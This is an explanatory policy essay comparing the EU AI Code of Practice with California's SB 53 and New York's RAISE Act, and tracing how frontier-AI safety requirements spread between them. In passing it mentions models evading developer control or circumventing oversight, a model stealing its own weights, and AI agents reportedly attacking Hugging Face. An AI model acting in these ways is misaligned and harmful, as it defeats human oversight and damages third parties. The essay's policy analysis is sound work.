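# What California and New York frontier AI laws took from the EU Code of Practice

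## What are the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and what would count as borrowing?

The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models. The EU's rules are in the 2024 AI Act and in a Code of Practice that explains how a company can comply with it. California's are in a 2025 statute usually known by its bill number, SB 53, and New York's are in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. All three deal with rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They all rely on a written account of how the company manages such risks, a report with each new model, and prompt notice to the authorities when something goes badly wrong.

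European rules may have spread to the United States, as they have in other fields (lawyers call this the Brussels effect). Or AI companies may have steered both European and American lawmakers toward practices the companies already followed. Either process would produce much the same texts, so telling them apart requires looking carefully at who wrote what, and when.

### The Code and the binding law behind it

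Independent experts wrote the Code. The European Commission says that its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks), appointed thirteen of them, and that they consulted more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments in three rounds. Two of the Code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter (from here on, "the Code") concerns only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

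*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, three of which have close counterparts in American law. A company that signs the Code writes a Safety and Security Framework, which defines tiers of risk and the protections it would add at each tier, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. By the time it puts a model on the market, it also gives the Office a Model Report, which must justify the conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. It reports serious incidents within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The public gets only summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, and only where necessary.

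Signing the Code is voluntary. The binding duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard for these duties. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, notes in its comparison of these laws that Meta has declined to sign. Meta therefore has to show alternative means of compliance, but it has the same four duties as other providers of models with systemic risk.

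Signing the Code does not provide a safe harbour either. The Code states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, whereas a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. Signatories do gain an easier relationship with the Commission, because it says it will focus on whether they keep to the Code.

Any claim about borrowing depends on which of these two layers a duty comes from. The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 55, which lawmakers in California and New York could have read in 2024. The duties to write a framework and to file a report with each model come from the Code, not Article 55, so a state that took them from Europe must have taken them from the Code or its drafts.

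### The two state laws

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

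SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. They must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten listed topics, and review it every year. When they release a model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish a more basic transparency report. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who blow the whistle.

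Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which run up to $1 million per violation. A large developer chooses much of what goes into its framework, but failing to follow that framework is a violation, so its promises have legal force once published. Companies publish their Californian frameworks on their websites, whereas they send their European ones to a regulator.

New York's law began as a separate bill from Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would then pass agreed changes, a New York practice known as a chapter amendment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's guide, describes a statute very close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, and ten framework topics. METR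 reads the New York text as requiring more detail on those topics. The differences are mostly administrative. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the New York law has no whistleblower provisions.

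### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Article 101 of the Act caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

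The AI Office has already begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. That delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the change was still under negotiation.

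SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

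Congress could override both state laws, and a clause in SB 53 provides that the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, there were only drafts of such federal legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House proposal from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

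### The order of events

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, supplies the Californian dates from January to September 2025.

| Date | Europe | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Work on the Code begins | |
| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Three public drafts of the Code | Wiener introduces SB 53 (7 January) |
| June 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; an expert group that Newsom convened publishes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy (17 June) |
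| 8 July 2025 | | Wiener rewrites SB 53, adding the main transparency duties |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | |
| 17 July to 5 September 2025 | | The Assembly amends SB 53 three more times |
| 29 September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 27 March 2026 | | New York's chapter amendment becomes law |

Wiener's rewrite of 8 July came two days before the final Code. The rewrite and the California report could have drawn on the AI Act and the Code's drafts, but not on the final text, which was not yet public. The last draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), differed substantially from the final Code, with sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk rather than ten. If a phrase in the 8 July bill matches something that first appeared in the final Code, the match needs an explanation other than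 borrowing from that text.

More than a thousand people, including AI company representatives, took part in the Code's consultations, and some may have had a fair idea of what the final text would say before it was published. But a claim that this knowledge reached California lawmakers would need its own evidence. The final Code itself could be a source only for the later amendments to SB 53 and for what New York did from that summer onward.

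California could also have influenced the Code. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", and the California legislature passed it before the first draft of the Code existed.

### What would count as borrowing

A provision is borrowed if its drafters took it from another text and would otherwise have written something different. Borrowing can be indirect. If the California report took an idea from a draft of the Code, and SB 53 took it from the report, then SB 53 borrowed it from the Code.

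The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the probability of finding it if the drafters borrowed, divided by the probability of finding it if they did not. Multiplying the prior odds of borrowing by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, both the Code and SB 53 call for a yearly review of the framework. If 90% of laws modelled on the Code had a yearly review, and 80% of other laws did too (these figures are invented), the ratio would be about 1.1, and the shared review would be almost no evidence of borrowing.

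An explicit citation is stronger evidence of borrowing when it concerns a particular provision. If a committee analysis stated that a deadline follows the AI Act, that would nearly prove borrowing, because people rarely credit a source they did not use. A passing reference to European law is much weaker evidence, since legislative staff routinely survey laws they don't intend to copy. The lack of any citation is weak evidence against borrowing, because an American legislator has little to gain from crediting the EU. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature credits the California report and the developers' own voluntary frameworks, and the EU appears nowhere in the act. I count that as modest evidence against direct borrowing.

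 Drafters who borrowed quietly would have left the same silence.

Long runs of identical words are almost as strong evidence of borrowing as a citation. The two state laws are an example of copying, since their lists of framework topics run in the same order and end with the same item, on the risks of internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The Code's list of what a framework must contain matches SB 53's much less closely. Single shared terms prove little, because some were already in use. For example, company safety policies had "framework" in their titles before the Code or SB 53 existed.

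Editors of old manuscripts look for shared mistakes, because two scribes can each get a line right independently but seldom make the same odd slip. Similarly, an arbitrary feature shared by two laws is evidence of borrowing if no common source explains it. SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, including some that have killed people. The Code also allows 15 days for serious harm to health or property, but only ten for a death. Someone copying the Code's timetable is unlikely to have arrived at SB 53's rule, though someone who took only the number might have. Shared arbitrary features can be strong evidence, but only if the search for other sources has been thorough.

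Ideas could have passed between the Code and the American texts through people who worked on both. The Code lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs, and Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. If one of them also contributed to an American text, borrowing would be more plausible. But this would not show which provisions were borrowed or in which direction, and some overlap is likely anyway because frontier AI policy is a small field.

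A law cannot have borrowed from a text that did not yet exist. Showing that the text came first adds very little evidence of borrowing, because every earlier law also came first.

A common source could produce nearly all of this evidence. If the experts in Brussels and the legislators in Sacramento each worked from the safety policies that AI companies had already published, the two texts would share a structure, a vocabulary and perhaps some odd details, and they might share advisers too, even if neither drew on the other. This is plausible, since the California Legislature's own findings describe the developers' frameworks as an existing industry best practice. Even a citation helps show borrowing only if it identifies where the provision came from, rather than a second place where the drafters had seen it.

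The best way to separate the two cases is to look for features that the Code has and the supposed ancestor lacks. For example, the Code requires a company to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and to describe how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. Neither requirement is in SB 53, which Newsom signed more than eleven weeks after the final Code came out. That is some evidence against borrowing from the Code, but it is weak. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener had good reason to keep his new bill light, and he could have used the Code's outline without its detail.

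## Where did the EU Code's requirements come from?

AI companies were writing safety frameworks before the EU asked for them. The experts who drafted the Code adopted the companies' basic method and many of their practices. In at least one place they copied the wording of a pledge companies had made at a summit in Seoul. They also added requirements that few companies met, some based on how older industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk.

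### Company safety policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in much the same way. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold) and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, or the company can't rule it out, the company commits to stronger safeguards.

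A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic tests for this partly by comparing how well people plan such a project with and without the model. For models past the threshold, Anthropic promises stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In May 2025 it applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

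Under this method, weaker models don't need heavy safeguards, but the company still chooses the threshold and judges its own test. The method still spread quickly. Every policy METR examined in August 2024 used capability thresholds, and twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The companies were partly responding to the British government. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that it urged them to publish their policies before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a joint pledge, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later.

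The signatories promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. If they could not keep risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The pledge had no legal force, but it meant that governments had already asked for some of what was "company practice" by the time work on the Code began.

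### What the drafters used

The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) ends with a list of sources: existing best practices, a workshop with AI providers, nearly 430 consultation submissions, several international agreements and, "most importantly", the AI Act. The international agreements include the Seoul commitments, and Article 56 of the Act requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account.

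The companies' method is easy to recognise in the draft. Its drafters suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model with certain capabilities would need certain protections. They wanted each company to define at least one tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which is very close to the Seoul promise on thresholds. In discussing tiers, they also asked readers whether a "nascent standard" already existed.

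The clearest sign that the Code drew on the Seoul commitments is a clause in its first draft that would have let companies redact information that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The Seoul commitments use the same twelve words in an exception to their promise of openness. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have written that phrase independently, so the clause almost certainly came from Seoul. The final Code instead has a plainer exception for sensitive commercial information.

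The AI Act gave the drafters a starting point for the framework duty. Recital 114, which the first draft cites, mentions "risk-management policies" as one way for providers to handle systemic risk. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, and Recital 114 gives little detail about what such a policy should contain, so the company policies were the obvious place to look for that.

Siméon Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, described the result in similar terms. The Code's Safety and Security Framework is what people in the field already called a frontier safety framework, Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, told his audience, and the Model Report is basically a system card. (A system card is the document in which a company describes a model's tests and limitations when it releases the model.)

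The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "best practice" by what providers of the most advanced models accept as best at the time. Several of its main requirements call for the "state of the art", which the glossary places beyond best practice. But The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art. Until someone settles it, the leading companies' own practices are likely to strongly influence what counts.

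### How much were companies already doing?

The most systematic comparison of the Code with company practice is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by Stelling, Yang and colleagues. It covers the measures under all sixteen safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft, from March 2025. For each measure, Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched public documents, such as safety policies and system cards, from more than a dozen companies and copied out the relevant passages. They found passages from at least five companies for more than half of the measures.

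That is good evidence that most of the draft would have looked familiar to the industry, but weaker evidence that companies were already complying. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance, and that they take no view on whether the Code or the policies are good. Five companies out of more than a dozen may also be a minority. A passage can be relevant to a measure but commit the company to much less than the measure requires.

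Companies also kept revising their policies while the experts were drafting the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists an OpenAI policy of 15 April 2025 and an Anthropic policy of 14 May 2025, both later than the third draft. Both companies had a chance to comment on the drafts. A match between the Code and a policy from 2025 could therefore mean that the company anticipated the Code. Matches with policies from 2023 or early 2024 don't have this problem.

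The British Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar view of the third draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, said the draft "largely draws on" companies' existing practices and on international promises they had already made. She saw value in turning these into a shared standard, but thought the Code would be more useful as a compliance tool than for raising standards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) took the more hopeful view that the final text would push companies toward safer practices.

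Which view is right depends on the requirement. Campos, a co-author of the Stelling study whose organisation also rates company policies, reviewed each commitment in the final Code. He thought the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable were close to what companies already did. Testing models for dangerous capabilities was also among their more advanced practices, though they did it unevenly, and some had released models well before publishing the system cards for them.

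He saw larger gaps elsewhere:

- **Looking for new risks.** Companies mostly chose a few risks in advance and tested for those. The Code also requires open-ended testing and a structured search for other risks.
- **Risk scenarios.** The Code requires companies to describe how each harm might come about. Campos knew of almost no company except Meta that had published such scenarios.
- **Estimates of probability and severity.** Some companies may have made these internally, but none published them.
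- **Measurable tiers.** Companies rarely said in advance which test result would make them stop.
- **Insider threats.** The Code requires protection against theft by employees and even by the model itself. Anthropic had narrowed its own security standard on insiders shortly before it released Claude Opus 4.

Some of these additions come from outside AI. Campos describes the Code's cycle of identifying, analysing, and accepting or reducing risk as traditional risk management, which the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries had each arrived at for different hazards. The Code's drafters could therefore have found it without looking at company policies.

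If a state law required a written scenario for each risk, with an estimate of its probability, that requirement would therefore be more likely to have come from the Code than from a company policy.

### Three requirements, from first draft to final text

The drafters published a second draft on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024) and a third in March 2025. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

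Model providers also had their own workshops. Campos counted more than ten and said that all the Western frontier developers took part in the process. In the last round, the chairs planned to invite civil society groups to additional workshops too, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Companies clearly had good access to the drafters, but what they gained from it varied a lot between requirements.

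| Requirement | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent expert testing, for example by the AI Office | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or a search finds no qualified evaluator |
| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |

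**External evaluation.** The AI Act gives companies considerable discretion. Its recitals mention "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code's first draft went further, as The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported at the time, though the Code's drafters openly wondered who would be qualified to do the testing.

Industry bodies called the external assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

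The Code kept the requirement to use external evaluators, with exceptions. A company can skip them if its model is no riskier than one that either has already gone through the Code's process or was on the market before the Code. It can also do without them if it searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

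The final Code demands more of companies after a model's release than the first draft did. The first draft said that companies "could" give independent researchers access. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, the final text requires companies to give an adequate number of researchers free access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also bars companies from retaliating against researchers who follow the rules. The companies' objections to this requirement seem to have won them little more than exemptions.

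The final Code's publication requirements are much weaker than the first draft's. The first draft would have required companies to publish their frameworks and model reports. It noted that companies commonly published system cards already, and asked how burdensome the requirement would be. By the third draft, companies had to publish only what was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks. The final Code requires summaries, again only where necessary, and exempts models that are similarly safe to earlier ones.

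Civil society groups objected throughout. CAIDP, a policy group involved in the drafting, complained that the third draft was moving away from the Act's aims on transparency and fundamental rights. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the final provision "underwhelming" in *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, the newsletter Transformer's account of the reactions.

Company lobbying is one plausible cause of the change. Another is the law, since Article 55 requires providers to report to regulators but has no provision on publishing frameworks. The chairs wrote that they had faced "challenging legal constraints", but did not link these to publication.

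Either way, the Code moved away from company practice on publishing frameworks. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish theirs, and many had done so. The state laws require large developers to publish their frameworks, so on this point they are closer to the Seoul commitments and the Code's first draft than to the final Code.

The Code's first draft named six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four of them. Discrimination became an example in a longer list that signatories must consider, and automated research became one of several capabilities that could lead to a systemic risk.

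The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in March that the range of risks had narrowed. After the final text came out, a group of EU lawmakers criticised the "last-minute removal of key areas", according to Transformer.

The four remaining risks almost exactly match those in OpenAI's original policy of December 2023, which were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. This could be a coincidence, because these were the risks most people in the field discussed. But the shorter list is closer to what companies had chosen for themselves.

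The drafters kept manipulation in the Code even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Google DeepMind then added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", the Code's term, to the version of its policy dated 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code. The Code seems to have influenced this change, though DeepMind had studied manipulation for years and may already have been planning it. Unlike the Code, California's SB 53 does not include manipulation in its definition of catastrophic risk.

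Both sides criticized the final text. The Future Society, a think tank, said in a statement quoted by Transformer that "providers got what they wanted", because companies would decide for themselves what level of risk was unacceptable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the burden on providers disproportionate. The Future Society's complaint is fair for risk thresholds, which the Code leaves to companies much as their own policies did, but less so for the rules on external evaluators.

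### Who signed, and who refused

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Commission updates, now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral, a French developer, called the rules "manageable" on the day they came out. Many of the other signatories are small firms that the Safety and Security chapter is unlikely to affect, since its drafters expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

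xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, in a statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* carried. It objected to the rest of the Code as harmful to innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. xAI must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

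Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The refusal does not show that the safety chapter was especially far from Meta's existing practice, because Kaplan objected to the Code as a whole and Meta already had its own safety policy. According to Campos, Meta was even ahead of its competitors in publishing risk scenarios.

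The signatures are also poor evidence that the Code matched company practice. Companies expected signing to bring less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company that disliked the text could still reasonably sign it to avoid having to prove compliance some other way.

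### Did SB 1047 influence the Code?

California's SB 1047 became public in February 2024, nine months before the first draft of the Code. The bill's term "safety and security protocol" sounds a lot like the Code's "Safety and Security Framework". The Code's drafters could easily have known about the bill, because it was the subject of a heated public debate in a small field.

There is no good evidence that the Code's drafters used SB 1047. The first draft does not include the bill among its sources, and the final chapter does not mention it. These omissions are only weak evidence that the drafters didn't use it, since Newsom had vetoed the bill six weeks before the first draft appeared, and a failed state bill would have been an odd authority for a European code to cite.

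The shared name is also weak evidence that the Code borrowed from SB 1047. Article 55 covers both the risks from a model and the model's security, so "safety and security" was a natural title, and "framework" was already the usual word in company policies. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. These were two of its more distinctive requirements, and the Code has no general requirement of either kind.

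## What did California's expert report take from Europe?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he asked three scholars how California should govern frontier AI. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which set out eight principles for lawmakers. If European ideas reached SB 53 indirectly, they most likely came through this report.

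The working group clearly used a European rule as a model only once, in its advice on thresholds, and that rule comes from the AI Act. Its report never mentions the Code or the Code's drafts, although two members of the group were helping to write the Code at the time.

### The working group and "trust but verify"

The three scholars were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers, and eighteen others contributed.

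In a December update, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, public comment and a final report by summer. The draft came out on 18 March 2025 and drew more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

The group took no position on any bill. Its central idea was "trust but verify": the state should use AI companies' expertise, because they know the most about their models, but someone independent must be able to check their claims. The group wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, let outside researchers test models, and protect employees who report wrongdoing. It also wanted a system for reporting harms.

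Senator Wiener said in March that his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53, according to CalMatters. At the time, the bill was much narrower than it later became. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, still described it as a whistleblower bill when the final report appeared in June.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association praised the March draft but later called the Code's burden on companies disproportionate. The two reactions are not quite comparable, since the draft was only advice. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs a California advocacy group on technology and democracy, complained that the draft mostly urged the state to wait and see.

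### Where European rules appear

The final report uses European rules in these places:

| Topic | What the working group cites | How it uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | The AI Act's term "general-purpose" models | Definition |
| Policy elsewhere | The AI Act, in a list of governments and international bodies working on AI | Background |
| Transparency in general | Public information on training data and copyright; disclosures about risk to governments and downstream firms | Example, then contrast, because existing rules leave gaps |
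| Training data | The AI Act's public summary of training data | Contrast, because more detail is needed |
| Safety practices | The AI Act's obligations, alongside SB 1047 and the Seoul commitments | Example |
| Open models | The AI Act's exemption for open models without systemic risk | Example |
| Whistleblowers | The AI Act's provisions and the EU Whistleblower Directive | Example |
| Compute thresholds | The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP | Example |
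| Thresholds based on use | The Digital Services Act's 45 million monthly users | Example |
| Flexible thresholds | The AI Act's Annex XIII and scientific panel | Model |
| Public feedback | Comments about harmonising with the AI Act | Summary of others' views |

Most of these are passing references, as expected in any survey of AI policy. The sections on third-party assessment and incident reporting cite no European rule.

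The report doesn't mention the Code, which is better evidence against borrowing than the similar omission in SB 53's findings. The Code's first draft had been public since November 2024, and with Bommasani on the team, the working group certainly knew about it. Academics usually cite what they use, and the report's 145 numbered references include bills that had not passed and companies' own model documentation.

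If the Code's drafts had shaped a major recommendation, the report would probably refer to them at least once. The omission could have other explanations, though. The Code was unfinished, the AI Act was safer to cite, and Bommasani may have wanted to keep his two roles apart.

### The one European rule used as a model

A threshold decides which companies or models a rule covers. Annex XIII of the AI Act lets the regulator look beyond the 10^25 FLOP threshold to other measures, such as the size of the model and its training data, the cost of training, test results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also issue a "qualified alert" about a risky model that the threshold misses.

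Bommasani and colleagues liked this flexibility because each measure has a serious weakness on its own. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether a law will apply. But compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't reflect how people use the model. The number of users is more closely related to harm, but nobody knows it until after release. Test results fall between the two, and experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust.

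The working group therefore advised lawmakers to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule and to make sure someone could later change both the number and the type of measure. It used the AI Act as its main example of how to do this.

The group did not get the basic idea from the Act, however. Just before turning to Europe, it quotes a 2024 comment to the US government, which argued that a single threshold metric was "inadequate for governance". Bommasani co-wrote that comment with many others. The group also cites his 2023 essay on tiers for foundation models, which he wrote before the AI Act became law. He would probably have recommended flexible thresholds even without the Act, but it gave him a working example.

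The report therefore borrowed from Europe in a fairly weak sense. The group was also more sceptical of training compute as a test than the EU had been. It said that compute should not be the only test and that, if lawmakers used it at all, it might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter.

### What the rest of the advice relied on

The report's main evidence on transparency is the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and others at Stanford had produced. It scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what companies did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

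The group drew its historical lesson from tobacco. Cigarette companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the evidence. When the federal government first required a warning in 1966, the companies lobbied successfully to keep it to a single line. The group concluded that companies must disclose what they know about risks, and that others must be able to check it.

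The working group drew little on Europe for this argument, and it disagreed with the European approach on who should see the information. Under the AI Act, disclosures about risk go mainly to governments and to firms that build on the model. The working group wanted policy to "often prioritize" public disclosure, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. It accepted that some sensitive information should go only to the government.

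The Code's third draft, which came out in the same month as the California draft, had already weakened the duty to publish frameworks and model reports. If the working group had been following the Code, it would probably have been more cautious about publication.

The group's visible sources on safety frameworks were American bills and company practice. It described bills in Illinois and New York that would have companies publish "safety and security protocols" and undergo yearly outside audits; the New York bill was an early version of the RAISE Act. This was the closest the group came to setting out detailed requirements for safety frameworks like those now in SB 53. It also noted that many companies had already published such frameworks, and suggested that these could help the industry agree on thresholds of risk.

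The working group used the oil industry as its historical example for **third-party assessment**. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group argued that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence.

Some commenters objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil companies, arguing that AI companies already publish far more about risks than those companies did. The objection is reasonable, and the group said it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. But the case for outside checks doesn't depend on bad motives, because an honest company can still miss problems in its own product.

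The group proposed a "safe harbor" that would legally protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for a safe harbor in an open letter in March 2024. The group compared the idea to existing protections for people who test computer security.

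The final Code similarly bars companies from retaliating against researchers who follow the rules. But Bommasani had co-written a paper proposing a safe harbor in 2024, and the idea was well known in the field by then. Both texts could easily have taken the idea from that earlier debate.

For incident reporting, the working group relied almost entirely on American systems from other fields. Its examples include federal reporting of aircraft accidents, vehicle defects, cyberattacks and reactions to vaccines. It also built on a 2023 recommendation by the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Some of the group's members had helped write that recommendation.

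It drew on these to recommend that reporting be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The list of reportable harms should start narrow, because too many reports would hide the important ones, and agencies should revise the list as they learn. Reports should go to whichever agencies have the relevant expertise.

The working group did not mention Article 55 of the AI Act, which would have been an obvious precedent because it already required companies to report serious incidents. The group also did not propose a deadline, so the 15-day deadline in SB 53 must have come from somewhere else.

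The group based its general account of AI risk on the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led with the backing of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. It added recent findings from AI companies, such as Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

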